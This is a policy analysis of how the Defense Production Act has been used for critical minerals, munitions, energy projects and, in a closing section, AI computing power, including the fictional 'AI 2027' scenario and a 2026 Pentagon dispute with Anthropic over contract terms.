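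In his 2022 determination, the president directed the Pentagon to support feasibility studies for "mature" projects. These studies assess whether a company can build and run a mine at a profit. The determination also covered modernization and the recovery of minerals from existing mines and waste, and it left all federal and state permit rules in force. The money did go to studies, as critics complain, but the president had asked for them.

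The determination provided no new money. Energy Connects' *Biden Invokes Cold War Powers to Boost EV Battery Production* reported that the determination could help miners access $750 million in the Title III fund. That amount equals the cap on the fund's year-end balance, and other defense projects also had a claim on it. Congress added more money later that year through the Ukraine supplemental and the Inflation Reduction Act.

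Trump's executive order of March 20, 2025, *Immediate Measures To Increase American Mineral Production* (Federal Register, 2025), went much further. It covered all officially listed critical minerals plus uranium, copper, potash and gold, and let the chair of a White House energy council add others. It gave the secretary of defense the president's powers under section 303. It also gave powers over loans, guarantees and purchases to the head of the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal lender that works mainly abroad.

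The 2025 order waives the Act's requirements for critical minerals, citing the national energy emergency that Trump had declared in January. This allowed the Pentagon to fund a new mineral without another finding from the White House or a vote of Congress. The Federation of American Scientists instead describes the order as a determination that critical minerals meet the requirements.

Bringing in another agency doesn't always save time. The DFC had received similar powers for pandemic supplies in 2020. Its officials told GAO that lending was slow because of "more applications and more complex interagency involvement" than they had expected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration's Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production* (2025). The order also depended on Congress for money. The reconciliation law of July 2025 supplied $1 billion for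 the Act and another $5 billion for critical minerals through a separate Pentagon fund.

### From a deposit to usable metal

A new mine has to get through five steps before a manufacturer can use its product, and the Act helps with some much more than others.

| Step | What has to happen | What the Act can do |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Geologists drill, and engineers study whether the deposit is worth mining | Pay for drilling and studies |
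| Permit | Agencies review the mine's effects and decide whether to approve it | Pay for the company's studies, but not shorten the agencies' reviews |
| Finance | The company raises money to build | Provide loans, guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies |
| Construction | Crews build the mine and processing plant | Pay for equipment, and give orders for it priority |
| Qualification | Customers test the product and approve it for use | Very little, beyond giving customers a reason to start early |

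Suppose these steps take three, five, two, three and one years, or 14 in all. Title III money might cut a year from the studies and remove the two-year search for finance, so the mine would open after 11 years. If the same money went to a project that already had its studies and permits, the first usable metal could arrive after four. A project's stage when it gets an award is therefore a better guide to the lag than the size of the award.

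Permits can take longer than in this example. Perpetua Resources, which plans to mine gold and antimony at Stibnite in Idaho, submitted its plan to the Forest Service in 2016 and received its last major federal permit in May 2025. It won its first Title III award in December 2022, more than six years after submitting the plan. To speed up permits, the 2025 order gave agencies 10 days to list pending mineral projects and another 10 to identify those they could approve immediately. But agencies still had to follow existing permit laws.

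Rare earth ore contains many similar metals, which a plant has to separate chemically before another factory can make magnets. The United States had a working rare earth mine in 2019, but the mine sent its concentrate to China for separation. A new mine would have added to those exports without producing anything a magnet maker could use.

### What the awards bought

The table lists the main mineral awards connected with the Act. The output dates are company targets, and some of them have slipped since.

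| Company and product | Determination or order | Award | What it paid for | Target for first output | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, light rare earths | July 2019 | November 2020, $9.6 million | Separation equipment | 2022 | Producing since 2023 |
| Lynas, heavy rare earths in Texas | July 2019 | June 2022, $120 million, later about $258 million | Plant | By mid-2026 | No output |
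| Perpetua, antimony | Unclear | December 2022, $24.8 million, with $34.6 million added in 2024 | Studies and permitting | 2028 | Construction began in October 2025 |
| Jervois, cobalt | March 2022 | June 2023, $15 million | Drilling and a refinery study | No date | No output; bankruptcy in January 2025 |
| Graphite One, graphite | March 2022 | July 2023, $37.5 million | Feasibility study | About 2030 | Study finished in April 2025 |
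| Albemarle, lithium | March 2022 | September 2023, $90 million | Mining equipment | 2025 to 2030 | Mine not reopened |
| Talon Metals, nickel | March 2022 | September 2023, $20.6 million | Exploration drilling | 2027 or later | No mine at the Minnesota site |
| South32, manganese | March 2022 | May 2024, $20 million | Early development | No firm date | No output |
| MP Materials, magnets and heavy rare earths | March 2025 | July 2025, $400 million in stock, plus guarantees | Plants and purchases | Mid-2026 for heavy rare earths, 2028 for the new magnet plant | Heavy separation starting, magnet plant due in late 2028 |
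| Guardian Metal, tungsten | Unclear | July 2025, $6.2 million | Preliminary feasibility study | No date | Study stage |
| Nova Minerals, antimony | March 2025 | October 2025, $43.4 million | Mining and refining | 2026 or 2027 | Too early to judge |

Five of the 11 awards, to Perpetua, Jervois, Graphite One, Talon and Guardian, paid for drilling, studies or permitting. South32's award was for early work, and Albemarle's was for trucks and other equipment at a mine in North Carolina that still needed permits. Only the other four awards went to projects that could have led directly to a product, and two of those went to MP.

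MP is also the only one of the ten companies that has clearly delivered. Graphite One finished the study it was paid to do on time, so the other awards shouldn't all be counted as failures, but the study doesn't supply battery makers with graphite.

The five awards for battery minerals came between 14 and 26 months after the 2022 determination, whereas the Pentagon signed its pandemic mask contracts within three weeks of getting Title III authority. It wanted the masks immediately, but most of the mines involved in the mineral awards could not have opened before the late 2020s even if the awards had come the day after the determination.

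Some of the largest recent mineral announcements were made under laws other than the Act. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends under a separate law, conditionally committed to lend $500 million to the rare earth company Phoenix Tailings (Mishra 2026, *US DoW's OSC announces $500m loan for Phoenix Tailings*). In August the Energy Department chose mineral and battery projects to share about $500 million from the 2021 infrastructure law. The department had canceled several awards that the Biden administration made under the same program (Bikales 2026, *DOE doles out $500M to minerals, battery projects*). Such cancellations are a risk for a mine that takes ten years to open, because at least two presidential elections will take place in that time.

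### The Lynas plant in Texas

Lynas, an Australian company, mines rare earths in Western Australia and separates them in Malaysia. In 2019 it was the largest producer of separated rare earths outside China, so it was an obvious choice to build an American plant. The Pentagon gave it a first contract, for planning and design, in July 2020, a year after the determinations, and added $30.4 million in early 2021 toward a plant for light rare earths in Texas.

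The Pentagon awarded Lynas the main contract, for about $120 million, in June 2022, almost three years after the determination. It covered a commercial plant for heavy rare earths. In August 2023 the Pentagon raised its contribution to about $258 million and agreed to reimburse Lynas for construction costs. This was section 303 money for new capacity. Lynas bought a site at Seadrift, on the Gulf Coast, and aimed to start production by mid-2026.

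Lynas then could not get approval for its original plan to dispose of wastewater from the plant, which would use large amounts of acid and other chemicals to separate rare earths. Other disposal methods would have cost more. Lynas was also still negotiating over who would buy the output and at what price, because the Pentagon had offered to pay for the plant without committing to buy what it made. In August 2025 Lynas warned investors that it might never build the plant. The Mountain Pass mine in California was still the country's only rare earth producer in November 2026, according to *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (Lazenby, 2026).

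In Malaysia, Lynas produced its first dysprosium in May 2025 and its first terbium, another heavy rare earth, the next month. It did this by adding equipment to a plant that already had workers, permits and customers. General Motors had similar advantages when it made ventilators at Kokomo. In Texas, Lynas had Pentagon money but had to start from an empty site.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon turned to the Malaysian plant, agreeing to a $96 million deal for supplies, but in July Malaysia announced that it would review the deal, according to *Lynas, South Korean magnet maker sign deal for Malaysia factory* (2026). The Pentagon is probably using another law for the purchase, since Title III does not cover work done in Malaysia. The deal might supply the Pentagon years sooner than a new plant in Texas. But the original aim was to avoid depending on another country's government, and Malaysia's review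 shows the risk of that dependence.

### MP Materials before the 2025 deal

MP bought the Mountain Pass mine in 2017, after its previous owner went bankrupt. In November 2020 it won $9.6 million under Title III for equipment to separate light rare earths. MP was already planning that work, which would cost roughly $200 million, so the award covered about a twentieth of the cost and probably did little to speed it up. MP began producing separated neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), the main ingredient of rare earth magnets, in 2023. That was about four years after the determination and a year later than planned.

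MP was also building its Independence magnet factory in Fort Worth, Texas, mainly to supply General Motors. In 2022 the Pentagon gave MP $35 million toward heavy rare earth separation through a program outside the Act. By mid-2025, MP had a mine, a separation plant and most of a magnet factory, and had already completed the slowest steps that Lynas still faced in Texas.

Chinese producers dominated the market, and prices were too low for MP to make a profit. Scheyder's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* reported that MP stopped selling to Chinese customers in 2025 and that its quarterly loss widened.

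### The July 2025 deal

On July 10, 2025, 112 days after the executive order, MP and the Pentagon announced a package of investment, guarantees and loans. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) argues that the package gave MP a basis for meeting American defense needs for the foreseeable future and for competing with foreign magnet makers. The package had five main parts.

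| Part | Terms | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | $400 million in preferred stock, plus a warrant to buy more | Section 303, according to MP's filings |
| Price floor | $110 a kilogram for NdPr, for ten years | Probably section 303 |
| Purchase commitment | A guaranteed market for all magnets from a new plant, for ten years | Probably section 303 |
| Government loan | $150 million for heavy rare earth separation | Office of Strategic Capital, outside the Act |
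| Bank finance | $1 billion for the new magnet plant | None; private lenders |

The stock and warrant would make the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder, with a stake of about 15%, according to *MP Materials lands multi-billion Pentagon deal* (2025). Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public Private Partnership with the Department of Defense* (2025) gives their initial price as $30.03 a share. MP could spend the $400 million on separation and magnet capacity immediately. Because the money wasn't a loan, MP didn't have to repay it on a fixed schedule if a plant opened late.

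The legal basis for buying the stock is the least certain part of the deal, because section 303 does not mention equity. The Pentagon can argue that the section lets the president "make provision" for new capacity and that buying stock is one way to do so. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress cautiously supported the deal and others asked for more detail on its legal basis.

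The price floor has a clearer link to the Act, because section 303 covers subsidies. If the market price of NdPr is $70 a kilogram, the Pentagon pays MP another $40 to reach the $110 floor, and MP keeps the metal to sell. On 1,000 metric tons, that costs $40 million. Under the price guarantees of the 1950s, the government took the unsold metal and had to store it. The Pentagon doesn't have to store anything under the new arrangement, but it also gets no metal to use in an emergency.

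The purchase commitment covers a second, much larger magnet factory, called 10X, in Northlake, Texas. The Pentagon guarantees the factory at least $140 million a year in operating earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first $30 million above that level goes to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon and MP split the rest equally. If the factory earns $200 million, MP keeps $155 million and the Pentagon gets $45 million. If it earns $100 million, the Pentagon owes MP $40 million.

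### What the deal has delivered so far

The price floor took effect on October 1, 2025 (MP Materials, 2025), less than three months after the announcement. It could work faster than any other part of the package because the mine and separation plant were already running. MP Materials (2026) reported a net profit of $9.4 million for the last quarter of 2025.

The price floor brought MP Materials $42.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 (MP Materials, 2026), or about $42 for each kilogram of NdPr sold. The company's mining and separation business had adjusted operating earnings of $36.7 million that quarter and would have lost more than $5 million without the floor. Prices then rose. For the fourth quarter, MP expected to sell about 1,000 metric tons at around $100 a kilogram and receive about $8 a kilogram in support, according to *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin,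 2026). That would cost the Pentagon about $8 million, a fifth of the first-quarter amount.

The Pentagon's annual bill could easily rise again. MP produced 1,018 metric tons of NdPr in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4,000 a year at that rate. Each $10 fall in the price per kilogram would add around $40 million to the bill.

Output has grown quickly, but most of that growth cannot be credited to the deal. NdPr production in the third quarter was 41% higher than a year earlier, but it had already doubled in 2025, when the price floor applied only to the last three months. MP was bringing a new plant up to full production and would have wanted to do so without the deal. The floor probably helped mainly by letting MP keep expanding without selling to China or running out of cash.

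Magnets can take a long time to qualify. MP had made its first magnets on commercial equipment by February 2026, but in November it was still preparing to ship saleable magnets to General Motors. Griffin reports that the company expected modest and uneven sales at first, with larger volumes in the second half of 2027, when deliveries to Apple should also begin. Even after new magnets qualify, a carmaker uses up its existing stock and introduces the new ones one model at a time.

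The heavy rare earth plant at Mountain Pass is designed to make about 200 metric tons of dysprosium and terbium a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025). MP had aimed to begin commissioning it in mid-2026. By November the first circuits were running, and the company expected commercial-scale production before the end of the year. If it meets that schedule, commercial-scale production will begin about 17 months after the deal and more than seven years after the 2019 determination on heavy rare earths.

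The 10X factory is the clearest test of the deal, because MP would probably not have built it without the guarantees. It is due to start up in late 2028, more than three years after the announcement. MP's chief executive, Jim Litinsky, describes its capacity as fully contracted, so it seems unlikely to face the weak demand that hurt the pandemic glove makers. The factory could still start late, and its magnets will also have to go through qualification.

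### Low prices and favored firms

Critics of the smaller awards argue that a grant cannot save a mine whose product sells for less than it costs to make. Their best example is Jervois, which stopped building its cobalt mine in Idaho in March 2023 because prices had fallen. Three months later, the Pentagon gave it $15 million for drilling and a study. Prices kept falling, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. Lithium prices also fell by more than 80% between late 2022 and 2024, which gave Albemarle little reason to hurry.

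Defenders reply that small sums at the right time can keep a useful project alive until private investors are ready. Perpetua's experience supports their case. The Pentagon's $59.4 million was less than 3% of the roughly $2.2 billion the company expected its mine to cost, but it helped pay for years of permitting work when Perpetua had nothing to sell. In October 2025, the mining company Agnico Eagle and the bank JPMorgan Chase agreed to invest $255 million in Perpetua.

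But Stibnite is mainly a gold mine, and the price of gold more than doubled between the first award and the start of construction. That increase probably did more to attract investors than the antimony the Pentagon wanted. Perpetua and Jervois both got money for early work, and the price of each company's main metal seems to have determined what happened next. Early money can preserve the option of building a mine, but building it is only worthwhile with a good price or a guarantee.

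Schadlow also criticizes agencies for relying mostly on grants and seldom using the Act's loans and purchase commitments. The Pentagon made about 208 Title III investments between fiscal 2018 and 2024, but Schadlow found few assessments of whether they had expanded any industry over the long term. The MP deal addresses the criticism about grants, since it provides a price and a buyer as well as money for construction.

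It also worsens the problem of favored firms. A grant gives a company a single advantage, but a ten-year price floor protects MP from falling prices that could ruin an American competitor. That could discourage investors from backing anyone else, which would undermine a policy meant to reduce dependence on a single source. Litinsky may be right in arguing that most of the rare earth projects now being promoted "simply will not work at virtually any price," but MP would benefit if investors believed him.

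Concentrating the money is still defensible. MP was years ahead of its American rivals, and spreading $400 million among ten early projects would probably have paid only for more studies. Backing the company with a working mine was more likely to produce magnets before 2030. The choice looks weaker over 20 years, when competition would matter more.

Congress is considering limits on such deals. In June 2026 a Senate defense panel proposed an oversight board and regular briefings for the Pentagon's stock purchases (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*). H.R. 7688 would bar the government from using the Act to acquire 15% or more of a company, about the size of its potential stake in MP. The bill would also deny Title III money to firms in which the president, the vice president, their close relatives or members of the Act's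 interagency committee hold at least 20% of any class of stock.

The same bill would limit each subsidy to one year, with renewals of up to 180 days. That would rule out a ten-year price floor like MP's. A separate minerals program in the bill would allow price floors for mines and processing plants in the United States and allied countries. Companies would need that exception because a one-year guarantee would expire long before a new plant like 10X made its first magnet.

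## Munitions, fuel and grid equipment since 2022

Unlike most of the mining companies, missile makers and refiners already had working factories when the government offered them money under the Act. The awards were still slow to arrive. Rocket motor makers waited 11 months for theirs after Congress voted money for munitions in 2022, and heat pump makers waited 17 months after President Biden authorized support for them. Most of the 2026 orders are too recent to have produced much.

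### Rocket motors

In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress voted $600 million under the Act for missile production and critical materials. The United States was giving Ukraine Javelin antitank and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles much faster than factories could replace them. Only two large American companies, Aerojet Rocketdyne and Northrop Grumman, made the solid rocket motors that power most such missiles.

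More than a third of the money, $215.6 million, went to Aerojet in April 2023. It paid to equip and modernize plants in Arkansas, Alabama and Virginia that make motors for the Javelin, the Stinger and a guided artillery rocket. The award was more than four times the amount above which an award normally needs an act of Congress, so it probably relied on the waiver Biden had issued that February.

The Pentagon promised faster production but set no public target for the number of motors. The closest is the Javelin makers' plan to increase output from about 2,100 missiles a year to 3,960 by late 2026, which would require nearly twice as many motors. Aerojet, which the defense company L3Harris bought in July 2023, still had construction under way in Arkansas more than a year after the award. Its existing lines kept delivering motors in the meantime, so the time from award to first delivery is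 not a very useful measure here. Monthly output before and after the expansion would be a better one, but the Pentagon seldom publishes it for motors.

In January 2025 the Pentagon made a smaller Title III award, $14.3 million, to Anduril, a young weapons company that was putting about $75 million of its own money into a motor factory in Mississippi. The factory opened for full-rate production seven months later, in August, with a planned capacity of 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026. The award probably saved little time, since it was about a sixth of the combined investment and Anduril, which had bought the business in 2023, was already well into the expansion.

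A few months later, Trump's *Memorandum on Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements* waived most of section 303's conditions for munitions and missile supply chains. Since then, the Pentagon has not needed a new determination or a congressional vote to finance another motor plant.

### The June 2026 munitions memorandum

The war with Iran depleted American missile stocks again in 2026, and on June 11 President Trump signed a memorandum that news reports described as invoking the Act for munitions. The text in the Federal Register (2026) uses only section 708, the power to approve voluntary agreements. Trump finds that limited capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks may threaten national defense, and he lets the secretary of war arrange agreements among firms. The memorandum does not order missiles, provide money or name any company.

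Even this step took nine months, according to Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy (Defense One, *Defense Business Brief*, 2026). He wanted rival suppliers to be able to discuss shared problems without breaking antitrust law, or to "essentially collude" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act*, 2026). Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) lists solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the tightest bottlenecks.

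The shortage of motor makers may be ending. Cadenazzi said that 10 to 12 companies now wanted to make solid rocket motors and that the Pentagon had to work out how to buy from them. The talks could also cover staffing, materials and certification. Faster certification might help the newcomers most, because even a company with a finished factory can't sell a new motor until a missile program has tested it.

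Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) said it was unclear what the agreements would add to the administration's existing dealings with contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Any gain would probably come from smaller suppliers, which have fewer chances to raise problems with the Pentagon and more to fear from an antitrust case.

No munitions agreement appears to have followed by early December. The attorney general must publish a finding in the Federal Register before an agreement can take effect, so one would be easy to find. FEMA's pandemic agreement took about five months, so a wait of almost six months does not yet suggest failure.

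In August the Pentagon asked companies directly for faster production and gave them 21 days to submit plans (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon gives industry 21 days to submit plans*). Twenty-six days after the deadline, it still had not disclosed what they proposed (Oliverio, 2026, *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*). Without the proposals, outsiders can't tell whether motors, money or something else is limiting output.

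### Heat pumps and transformers

On June 6, 2022, Biden signed five determinations under section 303, covering solar panels, insulation, heat pumps, hydrogen equipment, and transformers and other grid parts. They came with no money, but that August the Inflation Reduction Act provided $500 million for use under the Defense Production Act. The Energy Department used most of its half for heat pumps.

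The Energy Department awarded $169 million to nine heat pump projects in November 2023 and $63 million to others in February 2024. Some of the new production lines would take years to open. Mitsubishi Electric won $50 million toward converting part of a car-parts factory in Kentucky to make compressors, and planned to start production in October 2027, more than five years after the determination. GM had converted its Kokomo plant to make ventilators in weeks, but it had idle workers and an existing ventilator line to copy. The Trump administration canceled billions of dollars in clean energy awards in 2025, and it is unclear how many of the heat pump projects survived.

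The Act did less for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter buildings safely. Utilities were waiting two years or more for large ones, and only one American company made the special steel for their cores. In late 2022, utilities and home builders asked Congress for $1 billion to expand production under the Act, but Congress did not provide it. In April 2026, Trump issued a new finding that transformers were essential to national defense. Apparently no Title III money had gone to a transformer factory since the previous finding.

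### The April 2026 energy orders

Trump signed five energy determinations on April 20, 2026, covering coal power, natural gas, petroleum and the grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects* (2026). Like Biden's, they used section 303, but this time Congress had already approved the money, the $1 billion in the reconciliation law of July 2025, more than nine months earlier. A White House official told Axios that the Energy Department needed the determinations before it could spend any of it (*Trump invokes Cold War law in move to boost energy supply*, 2026).

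The White House budget office, OMB, released the first $500 million on June 3 (OMB 2026), and the Energy Department announced its first projects the next day. By August 27, OMB had released a total of $910 million (OMB 2026).

| Date announced | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Up to $425 million | Upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants |
| June 4 | Up to $75 million | A coal export terminal in Oakland, California |
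| October 5 | Up to $150 million | A 223-mile power line in Alaska |
| Mid-October | Up to $50 million | Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia |
| October 19 | $42 million | The Constitution Pipeline, from Pennsylvania to New York |
| October 22 | Up to $150 million | Refineries not yet chosen |

These announcements add up to $892 million, almost everything OMB had released. But most of the amounts are upper limits, and an announcement is not a signed contract. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026) describes only an "intent" to provide the money, and the line's $418 million cost is a preliminary estimate. The award lag for these projects is therefore still unknown.

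Politics also influenced the timing of the announcements. Roll Call reported that Republicans in contested midterm races appeared at the pipeline and Virginia events. Vice President JD Vance announced help for a refinery in Tyler, Texas, while campaigning for the Republican Senate candidate. The administration had not yet given an amount or a detailed plan.

Several of the projects face obstacles that the money can't remove. New York denied the Constitution Pipeline a water permit in 2016, and its developer gave up in 2020 but later revived it. State officials still oppose the project, and at the October event Representative Mike Lawler was still calling for its approval. In Oakland, the city tried to ban coal at the terminal site in 2016, which led to years of litigation. The Department of Energy expects the terminal to handle more than 10 million tons of cargo a year, according to its *Energy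 Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*.

Upgrades to existing coal plants and power lines should be quicker. Roll Call described the Virginia and West Virginia work as a two-year project that would add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity. The utility, Appalachian Power, expects $40 million of the money to go toward upgrading 14 miles of line near Lynchburg.

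The grid determination covers transformers and conductors as well as power lines, but the two grid projects announced so far build or upgrade lines, which doesn't add to the supply of grid equipment. If transformer factories are already full, the developer of a subsidized line has to wait like any other customer or get a priority rating, which delays someone else's order.

### The October petroleum memorandum

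On October 22 Trump signed another petroleum determination, which "could open up" federal funding, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Secretary of War to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that it used section 303, was addressed to the secretary of war, and included no projects or spending total. April's petroleum determination had gone to the secretary of energy, so the new one was probably meant to give the Pentagon the same power.

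The administration announced the $150 million for refineries the same day, but that money did not depend on the new memorandum. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) bases it on the April determination and says that the selection of projects is "ongoing". Six months after that determination, the department still had not named a recipient.

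The administration said the money would lower fuel prices, but experts were skeptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). A quick effect is doubtful because a refinery has to win the money, order equipment and install it before it can make more gasoline. The White House's text of the April determination listed long lead times and permitting among the reasons industry could not expand in time, and section 303 does not shorten permit reviews.

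Even a successful expansion would add little to national refining capacity, which is roughly 18 million barrels a day. The Energy Department expects the money to raise output by "millions of gallons per day". The Tyler refinery can process 74,000 barrels (3.1 million gallons) a day, according to Enerdata's *The US administration plans to expand 74 kb/d Delek refinery in Texas* (2026). Adding a second refinery of that size would raise national capacity by less than half a percent.

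Crude oil prices also depend on world supply. In March, the administration used the Act to support an oil facility off California that can produce about 50,000 barrels a day. The Strait of Hormuz, which the Iran war disrupted, normally carries 400 times as much, according to figures in WCBM's *Trump invokes Defense Production Act as war with Iran disrupts oil markets*. In April, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said gasoline might not return to its prewar price of $3 a gallon until 2027. The Fiscal Times' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Fund Energy Projects* (2026) reported that Trump said Wright was mistaken.

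### When the production clock starts

News reports date these uses of the Act from the president's signature, but a company usually can't start the funded work until it has a contract or is confident enough of getting one to risk its own money. The table lists the signature and the contract separately.

| Action | Power | Wait for the first award | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
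| Munitions money, May 2022 | Title III | 11 months | Motor plants expanded, effect on output unclear |
| Heat pump determination, June 2022 | Section 303 | 17 months | Some lines not due until 2027 |
| Transformer determination, June 2022 | Section 303 | Apparently no award | No new capacity from the Act |
| Energy determinations, April 2026 | Section 303 | 45 days to the first announcement, contract dates unknown | Too early to judge |
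| Munitions memorandum, June 2026 | Section 708 | Not applicable | No known agreement, too early to judge |
| Petroleum memorandum, October 2026 | Section 303 | No known award | Too early to judge |

If the Energy Department signed the Virginia and West Virginia contract in January 2027 and the work took two years, the new capacity would arrive in January 2029. As with the ventilators, the time taken by the use of the Act is counted from the determination, made in April, and would be 33 months. The work itself would account for 24 of those months.

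The transformer determination failed because nobody paid for a factory. It is too early to judge the April 2026 orders, but the Energy Department's authority to commit the $1 billion to new contracts expires on September 30, 2027. By then it will be clear how many of the announcements became contracts, though few of the larger projects are likely to be finished.

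## Using the Act on AI companies and existing data centers

A data center that is already running could, in principle, start work for a new user within days, whereas the energy projects of 2026 must first be built. The delay comes from settling who controls the computers and from the technical work of handing them over.

### The plan in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario of very fast AI progress in which a leading American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. In August 2027, White House officials draw up a contingency plan to use the Act to take the data centers of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

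In the scenario's "slowdown" ending, the president carries out a version of the plan that November. OpenBrain has just replaced its best model with a safer but weaker one, and its lead is shrinking. The heads of the rival companies agree to a "soft nationalization" in return for a place in the combined project. The president then uses the Act to shut down the most advanced AI projects of the top five rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. By December, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent.

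The paper doesn't claim that this would work against unwilling companies. It says that if the chief executives resisted, the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare." In its ending, nobody sues and the rivals accept token payments.

The scenario's figures imply a transfer of computing power equal to about 25 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the scenario's unit. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, renting that much would cost $1.2 billion a day. At that rate, the Pentagon's entire $30.4 billion request for the Act in fiscal 2027 would cover 25 days.

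### Rated orders for computing

If Congress renews Title I, a rated order in 2027 could put the government first in line for computing that a company already sells. Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor, considers this power well established and notes that the government already uses it to buy software and IT services (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, 2026).

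OpenBrain might place the orders itself. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to *AI 2027*, the company has a government contract with a DX rating, and it could pass that rating on to cloud computing companies as its suppliers.

Some of the grounds for refusing a rated order would limit this use of the Act. A supplier can refuse a private buyer that makes the item itself, so it could refuse OpenBrain, which runs its own data centers. The government could avoid this by placing the order and letting OpenBrain use the capacity. A supplier can also refuse orders for items it makes only for its own use, except up to the share it has sold in the past two years. Suppose a rival has 100,000 chips, rents 60,000 of them to customers and trains its own models on the other 40,000. It would have to accept rated orders for up to 60,000 chips, but it could argue that the other 40,000, which officials would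 most want if they meant to end its AI project, were for its own use.

The Commerce Department can override these exceptions, but the government would then be forcing a company to sell something it had kept for itself. That is much harder to defend than requiring the company to fill government orders first.

### Allocating a data center

The allocation power looks better suited to the plan. Section 101 lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent the president thinks necessary for national defense. The Act defines facilities to include buildings and services related to their use, so a data center almost certainly qualifies.

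Past practice also gives the government some support. During the Korean War, some manufacturers needed permission to use copper from their own inventories. In April 2020, health officials used the allocation power to make two companies sell a shipment of masks. Officials could arguably ration chips that an AI company already owns, as they did with manufacturers' copper. Unlike Truman when he seized the steel mills, they would also be acting under a law passed by Congress.

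The best counterargument is that the plan amounts to requisitioning. If allocation already allowed the president to take a company's plant and give it to a competitor, Congress would have had little need for the separate requisition power in Title II, which it later let expire.

Rozenshtein adds that courts are skeptical when agencies claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently used this principle, the "major questions doctrine", to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The allocation power also has few precedents. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents have barely used it since the Korean War. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from the Georgetown University research center CSET, supports using the Act more for AI but treats allocation as an extraordinary tool that may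 be better kept for emergencies.

Commerce's own allocation rules, issued in 2014, are another obstacle. They call for officials to spread the burden equitably among suppliers and not to make any supplier give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Taking most of the computing power of five companies to benefit a sixth would be hard to reconcile with these rules, though Commerce could change them.

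The government has a reasonable case for temporarily using the computers of OpenBrain's rivals in an emergency, if the owners still run them and receive a fair price. It has a weak case for permanently handing over the buildings and chips. The slowdown ending therefore fits the law better than the August plan does, because the president sells OpenBrain computing power instead of giving it the data centers.

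The Act would still help companies that agreed to the transfer. Section 707 would shield them from liability for breaking contracts with their existing customers, and a voluntary agreement would let them plan the handover together with less fear of antitrust claims.

The closest real case also involved a willing company. It shows that a company's consent can make an order fast but doesn't stop other people from suing. On March 13, 2026, the Energy Department ordered the oil company Sable to prioritize moving oil through a California pipeline that had been idle for more than a decade. Oil was flowing within days, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026). California then sued Sable for trespassing on state property, and Sable asked a federal court to rule that the order freed it from state law.

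### The 2023 reporting order

Officials planning to move computing power would first need to know where it is. They could once find out through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It used the Act's information-gathering power in Title VII to make owners of very large computing clusters report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. Companies training the most powerful AI models also had to describe their training, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

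This use of the Act was fairly quick. The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, and on January 29, 2024, a day after that deadline, the White House announced that Commerce had done so. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Republicans had attacked the reporting requirement as overreach. Rozenshtein points out that the requirement makes it harder for a company to argue in a later dispute that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all. He adds that it does little to show that an order to hand over a product would be legal, because such an order goes much further than a demand for reports.

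### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to change Anthropic's terms for military use of its Claude AI models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the military from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

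Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. According to the Associated Press report *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), officials threatened to end Anthropic's contract, label the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Act to use its products more widely without its approval. Amodei refused on February 26.

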